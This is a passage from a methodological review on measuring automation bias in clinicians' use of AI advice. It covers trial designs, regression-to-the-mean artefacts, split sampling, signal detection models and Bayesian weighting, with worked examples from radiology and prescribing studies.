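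*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017), an older experiment, shows how different the two parts can be. In it, 120 medical students used a simulated computer system to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned of the danger. For another three, it missed the danger and gave a false warning about a safe medicine. The remaining three had no decision support. The researchers randomised which patients were in each condition and whether the unsupported patients came first or last.

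| Decision support | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Comparing only correct and incorrect support would have shown a gap of 69.5 percentage points in missed dangers. The condition without support shows that 40.8 of those points were lost benefit and 28.7 were harm. For safe medicines, the gap was 59.0 points, and all but 2.1 were harm, since students seldom left out a safe medicine unless the software recommended it. Even within one experiment, the gap between good and bad advice can therefore be mainly lost benefit on one task and almost entirely harm on another.

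Lyell and colleagues could not tell which students had deferred, because no student saw the same patient twice. Each student also had only three patients without support, too few to rank students by skill. But the design measures average harm, and it needed fewer participants than three separate groups would have.

A more recent trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), made a similar comparison for AI explanations, randomising 111 novice medical students to misleading explanations, correct explanations or none. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over none. Most of the difference between the two explanation groups was therefore probably due to harm from the misleading explanations, although a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit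 from correct ones. Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence was not a reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct.

The physicians in the Qazi trial might resemble Teng's students or Lyell's students when they searched for dangerous medicines. A third group with no AI would have shown which. The existing comparison is still useful to a hospital that already relies on AI and wants to know what it would lose if the advice got worse.

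### Were senior physicians more vulnerable?

According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, the epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi and his colleague Francesco Branda say in a letter to *NEJM AI* that physicians in the Qazi trial with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable to the flawed advice than younger ones. If so, the trial would contradict the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones when the advice was wrong.

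The trial has two public registrations, and neither lists a comparison by experience. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) lists the diagnostic reasoning score as the primary outcome and the final diagnosis score as the secondary one. The university's other entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists the same two outcomes. A separate analysis plan could have included the comparison by experience, but unless this is confirmed, it is safer to treat the finding as exploratory.

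The comparison between senior and junior physicians would be weak evidence even if the investigators had planned it. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points between two groups of 25. A difference in vulnerability between senior and junior physicians would have to be about 16 points for the trial to detect it with the same confidence, and larger still if few participants were senior. A larger gap among senior physicians could also arise either because they lost more from wrong advice or because they gained more from right advice, for example if they were out of practice at exam-style cases.

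The two registrations score diagnoses differently, which affects the size of the main result. In *Trust or Verify?*, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earns two points, and each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list earns one. In the other registration, the best answer earns 18 points and each plausible diagnosis still earns one, so a physician misled by advice about the main diagnosis loses a much larger share of the score. Everett and colleagues gave the final diagnosis two points out of 19, so the 14-point gap in Pakistan and the 10-point gain from AI in the United States are not directly comparable.

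### The follow-up trial of prompts

In 2026, the Lahore team tested whether on-screen prompts could reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Two groups had the same recommendations, but one also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

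Both groups received the same advice, so comparing them shows whether the prompts helped. It is less clear that the prompts reduced automation bias. According to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light turned red when the three models' average confidence in a recommendation fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. A red light is thus new evidence that the recommendation is wrong. A physician who could not have found the error alone may reject the recommendation because of the red light, which is a different kind of deference to AI.

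An unaided phase would help to explain the improvement. If the prompts made physicians keep more of the right answers they had reached alone, then the prompts reduced over-reliance. If physicians mainly corrected cases they would have got wrong alone, the traffic light probably made up for a lack of skill. Investigators could also give a third group the accuracy figure without the light, because the figure encourages caution but contains no information about any particular case.

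This time, Lahore University of Management Sciences lists experience as a secondary question, along with gender and previous use of language models. But the planned analysis tests whether experience changes how much the prompts help, not whether experienced physicians are more vulnerable without them.

### Returning to unaided work

Investigators can add a final unaided phase to any of these designs, mainly to find out whether using AI has changed readers' own skill. Pedersen and colleagues tried to do this with endoscopists in Norway.

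A final unaided phase can also improve the estimate of AI's effect. Suppose readers score 70% in the first unaided phase, 78% with AI and 74% in the last unaided phase. Compared with the first phase, AI appears to have added 8 points. But if readers improved steadily through practice, they would have scored about 72% alone by the middle phase, so AI added about 6. In a long session, the same calculation can correct for steady fatigue.

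The calculation fails if the improvement came from the AI. Readers may have learned from its advice, in which case part of their later unaided score reflects the AI's help rather than practice. Only a comparison group without AI can separate the two. The final phase must also use new cases, because readers who see the old ones again may remember the AI's answers. If the experimenter planted errors in the AI's advice, the final phase should include some cases that resemble those the AI got wrong, to test whether readers have adopted its mistakes. The experimenter should correct those mistakes with the readers before they return to their patients.

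### Matching designs to questions

| Question | Suitable design | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which readers give up right answers after wrong advice? | Unaided, then assisted answer on the same case | Second look without advice on some cases |
| Does unaided skill predict over-reliance? | Separate unaided block before the AI phase | Enough cases, matched for difficulty |
| Do the AI's marks make readers search less carefully? | Crossover with a washout, or parallel groups | Marks visible from the start |
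| How much harm does wrong advice cause on average? | Random assignment to no advice, right advice or wrong advice | The same cases in all three conditions |
| Does answering first change reliance? | Solomon four-group design | The same prepared advice for everyone |
| Does using AI change unaided skill? | Final unaided phase | Comparison group that never uses AI |

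## Analysing the link between baseline and AI effect

Plotting each reader's improvement with AI against their baseline score without it will usually make the weakest readers appear to have gained most, even if AI helped everyone equally. Improvement is the assisted score minus the baseline score, so any luck in the baseline score affects both axes.

Suppose two radiologists are equally good, but one has an unlucky set of cases and scores 65% without AI, while the other scores 85%. If both then score 80% with AI, the first appears to gain 15 points and the second to lose 5. This difference comes entirely from luck in the baseline scores. It is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad measurement to be followed by a more average one.

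Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, show how strong the illusion can be. They generated random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary participants in a brain stimulation experiment, with no treatment effect and no relationship between the two scores. Baseline and change still correlated at −0.67. Splitting the participants at the median baseline did not help, because the lower half appeared to improve significantly and the upper half to get significantly worse. Their example is extreme, since the baseline scores contained only chance, but the same mistake has affected real trials. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that many trials of blood pressure drugs found the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial pressure, and that this link disappeared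 under more appropriate analysis.

### How chance error creates a slope

The algebra is easiest with error scores, for which a higher number means a worse reader. Each observed score is a true error rate plus chance:

unaided error: *u* = *U* + *e*

assisted error: *a* = *A* + *f*

Suppose AI reduces every reader's true error by the same amount *d*, so that *A* = *U* − *d*. The observed improvement is then:

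*u* − *a* = *d* + *e* − *f*

The slope of improvement on unaided error is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of unaided error. Because *d* is the same for everyone, it contributes nothing to the covariance. If the chance errors in the two phases are independent, *f* contributes nothing either. Only *e* remains, because it is part of both quantities:

slope = var(*e*) / [var(*U*) + var(*e*)] = 1 − reliability

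In the earlier example of a 30-case test, reliability was 0.51, so the slope would be 0.49. A reader whose baseline error was 10 points above average would appear to gain 4.9 points more than an average reader. With 120 cases and a reliability of 0.80, the same reader would appear to gain 2 points more. Using accuracy instead of error reverses the sign of the slope but not its size.

If AI really does help some readers more than others, the true link and the artefact add together. Let *β* be the extra improvement for each extra point of true unaided error:

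observed slope = *β* × reliability + (1 − reliability)

With *β* = 0.2 and a reliability of 0.51, the observed slope is 0.59, about three times the true slope. With *β* = −0.2, meaning that AI helps the stronger readers more, the observed slope is still 0.39, so the analysis would wrongly suggest that AI helps the weaker readers more.

The artefact is smaller if readers answer the same case twice within minutes, because they often keep a lucky guess, which then counts in both scores and doesn't affect the measured improvement. It disappears only if readers keep all their lucky and unlucky answers, in which case the AI has had little chance to influence them.

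If researchers subtract readers' baseline score from their assisted score and plot the difference against the same baseline, chance error in the baseline affects both axes. This happens even when the baseline comes from a separate block of unaided cases.

### Ceilings and floors

Baseline and improvement can be linked even when scores are measured perfectly, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. A reader who is right 94% of the time can gain at most 6 percentage points, while one who is right 60% of the time can gain 40. If AI corrected a third of each reader's mistakes and introduced no new ones, the stronger reader would gain 2 points and the weaker one about 13.

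A floor effect can make weak readers look resistant to wrong advice when they would have got few cases right without it, as with the primary care physicians tested by Xu and colleagues. Similarly, a ceiling effect can make strong readers look unresponsive to good advice because they have little room to improve.

*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) lists these limits among the reasons to be cautious about analysing change scores. No statistical correction can recover information that was never collected because a test was too hard or too easy.

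### Yu's study of 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of whether unaided skill predicts the effect of AI. It analysed the judgements of 140 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases. For each case, the radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture. In the assisted condition, they could see the AI's probabilities. The study treated the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth and measured error as the distance from it.

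The data came from two designs. In the first, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without it. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in four sessions, two weeks apart. Each of these radiologists read every case four times: with AI only, with clinical history only, with both, and with neither.

After statistical adjustment to reduce the influence of chance, the estimated effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from an increase in error of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

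To test whether unaided error did any better, Yu and colleagues used split sampling, which measures baseline skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. To avoid wasting data, they took one unaided case at a time, used it to calculate improvement, and estimated the radiologist's baseline from all the other unaided cases. To show why split sampling was necessary, they also ran a naive analysis that used all the cases to calculate both unaided error and improvement.

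| Relationship with unaided error | Slope (95% CI) | Corrected for measurement error (95% CI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Improvement, same cases used for both | 0.309 (0.155 to 0.463) | 0.357 (0.179 to 0.536) |
| Improvement, split sampling | 0.066 (−0.083 to 0.215) | 0.077 (−0.097 to 0.251) |
| Assisted error, split sampling | 0.647 (0.492 to 0.802) | 0.749 (0.570 to 0.929) |

From the naive analysis in the first row, one would conclude that a radiologist with 10 more points of unaided error gains about 3 more points from AI. With split sampling, most of that slope disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured how well radiologists ranked cases with a finding above cases without it.

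Unaided error still strongly predicted assisted error, as the last row shows. A hospital could therefore use an unaided test to predict which radiologists would perform well with the AI tool, but the test would be a poor way to choose who should receive the tool.

The last two rows can also be used to check the correction. Assisted error is unaided error minus improvement, so the two corrected slopes should add up to about 1, but they add up to 0.83. This may be chance, or the reliability of the baseline may have been lower than the 0.86 used in the correction. A reliability of about 0.71 would give slopes of 0.09 and 0.91, which would not change the conclusion.

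### What the null result leaves open

Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI, which is a poor measure of susceptibility to wrong advice. Suppose the AI gives good advice on 90% of cases. One radiologist ignores it, and another always follows it, gaining 2 points on each case with good advice and losing 18 on each case with bad advice. The overall effect is zero for both, although only the second over-relies on the AI.

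The AI in this study was seldom badly wrong. Its probability was within 20 points of the truth for 176,130 assessments and more than 80 points away for only 371. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average in the first group and rose by 16.8 in the second. The regressions on unaided skill did not test whether very wrong predictions harmed weaker radiologists' accuracy more than that of others.

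The result is also compatible with a modest link between skill and overall benefit. The upper end of the corrected confidence interval is 0.251, so a radiologist with 10 more points of unaided error might gain 2.5 points more from AI. That difference would be large in this study, where the estimated effects of AI on individual radiologists differed by less than 3 points.

There were signs of a link for some individual findings. Yu and colleagues conclude that unaided error is a poor predictor here too, but their supplementary table gives a p-value of 0.038 for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, after correction for testing 15 findings. The unadjusted p-value for lesions was smaller than the one for abnormality, so the usual form of the correction would count both as significant. In both cases, radiologists with more unaided error gained more from AI.

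Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed a larger version of the same dataset, with 227 radiologists and a third design in which they reviewed each case again with AI. Martin also used split sampling, but scored answers as right or wrong. Radiologists gained 0.34 percentage points less from AI for each additional standard deviation of unaided accuracy (p = 0.052). This figure rose to 0.69 points (p = 0.005) when the model also included calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among the 140 radiologists thought to match Yu's sample, the model with calibration gave 0.43 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

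The larger sample makes it more likely that weaker radiologists gain a little more. But Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and calibration is calculated partly from accuracy. Luck in the accuracy score therefore affects both predictors, which makes the change from 0.34 to 0.69 hard to interpret.

### Split sampling and its limits

Researchers can build split sampling into a study's design. They can start with an unaided block used only to measure skill. In a later block, they can randomly assign cases to AI or no AI and calculate the effect of AI within that block, so that the baseline score plays no part in the calculation.

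Splitting the unaided cases into two sets removes luck on particular cases, such as a correct guess, but not luck that lasts for a whole session. If a radiologist slept badly and does poorly on every unaided case that morning, both sets will understate their skill. It is therefore better to measure baseline skill in a separate session than to split a single unaided session afterwards.

Split sampling also makes a real link look weaker than it is. Chance error in the baseline no longer creates a slope, but it still makes differences between readers harder to detect. The expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the baseline's reliability, so with a 30-case baseline and a reliability of 0.51, researchers would see about half the true slope.

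### Correcting for an unreliable baseline

After split sampling, researchers can estimate the true slope by dividing the observed slope by the reliability. In the example above, an observed slope of 0.10 becomes about 0.20. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction reduces bias but adds no evidence that the link exists.

Split sampling has to come before dividing by reliability, because otherwise the division enlarges the artefact along with any real link. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Yu and colleagues found a slope of 0.927 when they used the same cases to measure unaided error and improvement. The correction raised it to 3.145, which would mean that each extra point of unaided error came with more than three extra points of improvement. With AI, the radiologists who were worst alone would then have been far better than their colleagues. With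 split sampling, the corrected slope was 0.901, and its confidence interval was wide (0.170 to 1.633).

If split sampling is impossible, researchers can subtract the expected artefact first. Lega and colleagues describe this approach, which they credit to Blomqvist. For error scores, the formula is:

true slope = [observed slope − (1 − reliability)] / reliability

For atelectasis, the published figures imply a reliability of about 0.29. With that value, the formula gives a slope of about 0.75, which is reasonably close to the split-sample result. But this slope depends heavily on the reliability estimate, and the formula assumes that chance errors in the two phases are independent.

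Lega and colleagues also describe Oldham's method, which correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. It assumes that chance error is equally large in both phases, which is unlikely if AI makes readers more accurate. With 30 cases, raising everyone's accuracy from 75% to 90% roughly halves the variance due to chance. With the earlier spread of 8 points in true skill, Oldham's method would give a correlation of about 0.18 between average error rate and improvement even if AI had helped everyone equally.

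Researchers can also use two imperfect measures of the same skill. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 online participants to judge whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. They measured skill on 80 photographs that everyone judged without AI, and the effect of AI on the other 80. Participants gained 1.57 percentage points less from AI for each additional standard deviation of skill.

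To correct this figure, Caplin and colleagues repeatedly split the 80 photographs that each person judged unaided into two random halves and used the score on one half to predict the score on the other. This reduces the influence of luck, which mostly doesn't carry over between halves as skill does. The estimate rose to 3.86 points but became much less certain, with its standard error rising from 0.50 to 1.98, even though each person had made 80 baseline judgements on a quick and simple task.

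### A control group that repeats the task

A control group shows how much of the apparent link would have arisen without AI. Its members take the same baseline test and then diagnose the later cases without AI advice. Regression to the mean affects them as much as it affects the readers who receive AI advice.

In the 30-case example with a true slope of 0.2, a researcher who used the baseline to calculate improvement would find slopes of about 0.59 in the AI group and 0.49 in the control group. The difference of 0.10 is the part due to AI, and dividing it by the reliability of 0.51 gives the true slope of 0.2.

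A control group also lets researchers correct for practice effects, which split sampling does not. Weaker readers may improve more with practice because they have more to learn about the task or the software. If everyone works unaided first and with AI second, that extra improvement will look like a benefit of AI. The control group gets the same practice, so researchers can subtract its improvement.

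The experiment by Caplin and colleagues had both safeguards. They randomly gave AI to 493 participants and had the other 239 judge every photograph alone. One standard deviation of extra skill on the first set of photographs predicted 4.05 points of extra accuracy on the second set among participants who never had AI, compared with about 2.5 points among those who did. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants, and neither regression to the mean nor practice can explain this. Judging ages requires no special training, though, so the result may not apply to radiologists or dermatologists.

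### A model of skill and wrong advice

All these methods can still miss over-reliance if they average results across correct and incorrect advice. To find out whether weaker readers are harmed more by incorrect advice, researchers need to vary whether the advice is correct and test whether the effect of correctness depends on the reader's skill.

The cleanest design has a baseline block followed by cases with no advice, right advice or wrong advice, assigned at random for each reader. A suitable model for the second block is:

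log-odds of a correct final answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*W* + *β*₃*R* + *β*₄(*S* × *W*) + *β*₅(*S* × *R*) + reader effect + case effect

Here *S* is the reader's baseline skill, standardised so that the average reader scores 0. *W* is 1 if the advice is wrong, and *R* is 1 if the advice is right. Each is 0 otherwise, including when there is no advice. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reader's probability of being right to their probability of being wrong.

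The coefficient *β*₁ shows how strongly baseline skill predicts unaided answers in the second block. *β*₂ is the effect of wrong advice on a reader of average skill, and would normally be negative. The most important term, *β*₄, shows how that effect changes with skill. If it is positive, wrong advice harms skilled readers' accuracy less. If it is close to zero and precisely estimated, wrong advice lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by about the same amount for skilled and unskilled readers.

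If every reader gets advice on every case, a study can estimate only the difference between *β*₄ and *β*₅. A researcher could then mistake weaker readers' greater benefit from correct advice for greater gullibility.

#### Why correctness should be random

Errors made by a working AI system tend to fall on hard cases. In the age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues, people without AI were right on 70% of the photographs the AI got right and 53% of those it got wrong. AI lowered the accuracy of a participant of average skill by about 17 percentage points on the photographs it got wrong. The loss was 1.6 points larger for each additional standard deviation of skill, but the standard error was 1.3, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

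The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians' accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% after they reviewed the AI's output when the AI was right, and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. These effects clearly differed (odds ratio 3.86, 95% CI 2.33 to 6.39), but clinicians' lower starting accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong shows that those cases were harder. The study found no clear difference in improvement between more and less experienced clinicians. That comparison combined right and wrong advice, so it does not show which group was easier to mislead.

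Randomly assigning whether the advice is correct solves this because the same case appears with wrong advice for some readers and right advice for others. When researchers study an AI's real mistakes, the correctness of the advice is already fixed, but they can randomly assign whether readers see it. Comparing readers with and without advice on the cases the AI got wrong still gives a fair estimate of the harm.

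#### What the reader and case effects do

Answers from the same reader tend to be alike, as do answers to the same case, so a model that treats all answers as independent will overstate the amount of evidence. The reader effect accounts for differences in ability that the baseline test missed, and the case effect accounts for differences in difficulty. The case effect is particularly important for wrong advice, since a study may have thousands of answers but only a dozen cases on which the AI was wrong.

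The model should also allow the effect of wrong advice to vary between readers and between cases, because equally skilled readers differ in how much they trust the AI and some wrong suggestions are more convincing than others. If it doesn't, the estimate of *β*₄ can look much more precise than it is.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used models of this kind, with effects for respondents and cases. Each clinician judged four cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. One unaided case per clinician is enough to estimate the average effect of advice in a large group but far too little to measure each clinician's skill, so a study like this could not estimate *β*₄ usefully.

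Even with a good baseline, estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which had 60 participants in each of four groups and 3,840 decisions in all, had about an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 3.7 percentage points, but an interaction had to be at least 5.9 points to be detected as reliably. If a study of 20 radiologists finds no interaction between skill and wrong advice, that is probably very weak evidence that none exists.

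#### The choice of scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how researchers measure harm. The table shows three invented results for a stronger and a weaker group of readers. In cases where the AI's advice is wrong, the stronger group is right 90% of the time unaided and the weaker group 60%. In all three results, readers correct none of their own mistakes.

| Correct with wrong advice (stronger, weaker) | Fall in points | Correct answers given up | Odds of being right multiplied by |
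|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70%, 40% | 20, 20 | 22%, 33% | 0.26, 0.44 |
| 63%, 42% | 27, 18 | 30%, 30% | 0.19, 0.48 |
| 80%, 40% | 10, 20 | 11%, 33% | 0.44, 0.44 |

In the second row, both groups lose the same share of their correct answers, but the log-odds model would show wrong advice harming the stronger group more. In the third row, the model would show no interaction, although the weaker group loses three times the share of its correct answers that the stronger group does. Researchers should therefore convert the model's results back into predicted accuracy for readers at different skill levels. If they have answers to the same cases before and after advice, they should also report harmful switches.

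### What adjusting for baseline can and cannot do

Many trials use baseline scores in a simpler way, by adding them to a model that compares people with and without the intervention. This is called analysis of covariance:

later score = *a* + *b* × baseline + *c* × group

The coefficient *c* is the estimated effect of AI. Adjusting for baseline makes this estimate more precise because differences in skill account for some of the variation in later scores. If the correlation between baseline and later scores is 0.6, adjustment removes about 36% of the unexplained variance, so a trial needs about 36% fewer readers for the same precision. Clifton and Clifton show that *c* is the same whether the outcome is the later score or the change from baseline, as long as the model includes the baseline.

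This greater precision doesn't show whether AI affects strong and weak readers differently, because the model has only one effect for all readers. The model also can't distinguish readers who abandon a correct answer from those who never had it. If wrong advice lowers average scores by 10 points, the average harm is still 10 points after adjustment, regardless of which readers were harmed.

Adjustment is more informative when the baseline is measured on the same cases in which the AI gives wrong advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 258 participants planned trips in six conditions that differed in complexity and uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, and people seemed much more vulnerable on complex tasks. But the accuracy of their first answers, given before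 they saw the advice, followed almost the same pattern. Adjusting for those answers reduced the test statistic for complexity from 14.02 to 4.26, which was no longer significant. Average accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% after the wrong advice, so most of the apparent vulnerability was difficulty with the task.

When researchers compare groups that they did not create at random, adjusting for an unreliable baseline can fail to remove much of the difference in skill. Suppose consultants' true accuracy is 10 points higher than residents', both groups are equally inclined to follow wrong advice, and the advice lowers everyone's accuracy by the same number of points. If the baseline test has a reliability of 0.51 within each group, adjustment will remove only about 5 of the 10 points. Residents will still appear about 5 points more vulnerable than consultants with the same baseline score,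 and a researcher could easily mistake this difference for automation bias.

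## Estimating skill and reliance as separate quantities

Adjusting for a baseline score is meant to remove differences in skill from a comparison. Researchers can also model how a reader gets from evidence to an answer, and estimate skill and the AI's influence as separate parameters. These models require more assumptions than counting harmful switches, but they can show whether two readers who switch at different rates also differ in how they treat the AI.

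### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory uses a number to represent how likely disease seems to a reader looking at a scan. Scans that show disease tend to produce higher numbers than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the numbers in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reader's discriminability, *d*′. A reader with a *d*′ of 0 can't tell disease from health.

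The reader also needs a cut-off above which to call disease. This is the decision criterion, *c*, measured here from the midpoint between the two averages. A criterion of 0 favours neither answer, and a positive one means that the reader wants stronger evidence before calling disease. The two numbers determine how often the reader is right:

detection rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

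Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Researchers can work backwards from the observed rates, using *z* for the inverse of Φ:

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Now suppose the AI displays a "no disease" message, and readers respond by raising their criterion from 0 to 0.5. The message adds no information about what the scan looks like, so their discriminability stays the same.

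| Discriminability | Criterion | Diseased scans detected | False alarms on healthy scans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

When the message is correct, both readers raise fewer false alarms. When it is wrong, the weaker reader's detection rate falls from 69% to 50% and the stronger reader's from 84% to 69%. If their impressions of the scans don't change, the weaker reader loses 28% of correct detections and the stronger reader 18%, although the message moved both readers' criteria by the same amount. More of the weaker reader's correct detections had barely met the original criterion, so a small shift reverses them.

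The rate of harmful switches per initially correct answer therefore still depends partly on skill. The log-odds model from the previous section does better, because the false message multiplies the odds of detection by nearly the same factor for both readers (0.45 for the weaker and 0.42 for the stronger). A probit model, which uses *z* in place of log-odds, would show exactly equal effects for both. Probit is the better choice for researchers who think of bias as a shift in the criterion.

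Estimating such a shift for one reader requires many judgments. Suppose a reader with a discriminability of 1 judges 30 diseased and 30 healthy scans alone, then another 30 of each with a "no disease" message. The standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.25, so a true shift of 0.5 would be barely detectable. Half of the messages would also be false, because half of the scans show disease, and readers might notice this.

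### How large should the shift be?

Two readers with the same shift are not necessarily equally credulous. In this model, a scan at distance *x* from the midpoint changes the log-odds of disease by *d*′ × *x*. If the AI's message is *k* times as likely for a healthy scan as for a diseased one, an ideal reader should raise the criterion by:

ideal shift = ln(*k*) / *d*′

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of both diseased and healthy scans, so *k* is 80/20, or 4. Suppose also that half of the scans are diseased, that both kinds of error are equally costly, and that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reader's. The ideal shift is then 1.39 for the weaker reader and 0.69 for the stronger one. With these shifts, on diseased scans that the AI wrongly calls healthy, the weaker reader would give up 73% of their correct detections and the stronger reader 26%. A weaker reader who gives up only 28% may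 be trusting the AI too little, which fits the earlier result that weaker readers should usually defer when they disagree with a more accurate AI.

The same formula shows how much weight each reader gives the message. If both readers shift their criterion by 0.5, the weaker reader treats the message as if the AI were right 62% of the time, and the stronger reader as if it were right 73% of the time. By this standard, the stronger reader trusts the AI more. Researchers need to decide in advance whether equal bias means an equal shift in the criterion or equal weight on the message, because the same readers can rank differently under the two definitions.

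### Thresholds that depend on skill

Readers set different criteria even without AI. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* reports discriminability and criterion separately for six examiners who classified lesions of the parotid, a salivary gland. Discriminability ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two examiners with the lowest values were also the most inclined to call a lesion malignant. With only six examiners, this pattern could be due to chance. The lowest estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.34.

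Much larger datasets support the same conclusion. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* puts the number of potential pneumonia cases at more than 4 million. With random assignment, each radiologist sees a similar mix of patients, so differences in how often they diagnose pneumonia must come from the radiologists.

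If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. But an early abstract by Chan, *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. Differences in skill can explain this. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, a radiologist with a discriminability of 2 and a criterion of 0 would diagnose 227 patients and miss 16 cases. Another, with a discriminability of 1 and a criterion of −0.25, would diagnose 438 and miss 23.

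Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimate in the working-paper version that skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. Stanford FSI reports that it can explain nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Radiologists in the model consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure of spotting pneumonia sensibly choose a lower threshold for diagnosing it.

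In a study of AI advice, a radiologist who calls pneumonia despite a "no disease" message from the AI may distrust the AI, or may have a low threshold for calling disease. Researchers should therefore compare each reader's threshold with and without the message, rather than compare thresholds between readers who all have AI.

The method of Chan and colleagues doesn't require an experiment, but it does require that cases be assigned close to randomly and that there be some way to find out later which ones radiologists missed. Even then, the data narrow the possible values of skill and preferences without always determining a single value for each. A hospital could use the same approach to study AI only if it also had comparable cases read without AI.

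### Comparing radiologists with a Bayesian standard

When readers give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can see how far the AI moved their judgements. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in November 2025, used such probabilities to estimate how much weight radiologists give to AI. They drew on the chest X-ray experiments that Yu and colleagues also analysed, and for this estimate used the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients both with and without AI.

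Their model is:

log-odds with AI = AI weight × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + own weight × log-odds without AI

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. A perfect Bayesian, someone who combines evidence exactly as probability theory requires, would set both weights to 1 and calculate the likelihood ratio after taking into account what they already knew from the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as an AI weight greater than the own weight, and call the reverse automation neglect.

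To find the Bayesian answer, they trained a statistical model to predict the verdict of five expert radiologists from each participant's unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then compared three accounts of how participants updated their beliefs. In the one that fitted best, participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.87, and they treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Underweighting the AI and assuming this independence are separate mistakes, and the second is a version of the correlation neglect described earlier.

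An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist working alone puts the probability of disease at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, so if it were independent evidence, the odds should rise to 6, or 86%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist moves only to 67%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow on the X-ray as the radiologist, its prediction might multiply the odds by only 1.2. The correct probability would then be 64%, and the radiologist would have moved too far despite underweighting the AI.

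The same two mistakes can explain why the radiologists did not improve on average, even though the AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of them. Gains in some assessments almost exactly offset losses in others. In about a quarter of assessments, treating the AI as independent did not exaggerate what its prediction added, and radiologists' probabilities moved about 11 points closer to the experts' verdict. In just over half, it exaggerated the evidence, and they moved about 3 points further away. In the remaining fifth or so, it got the direction of the evidence wrong, and they moved about 4 points further away.

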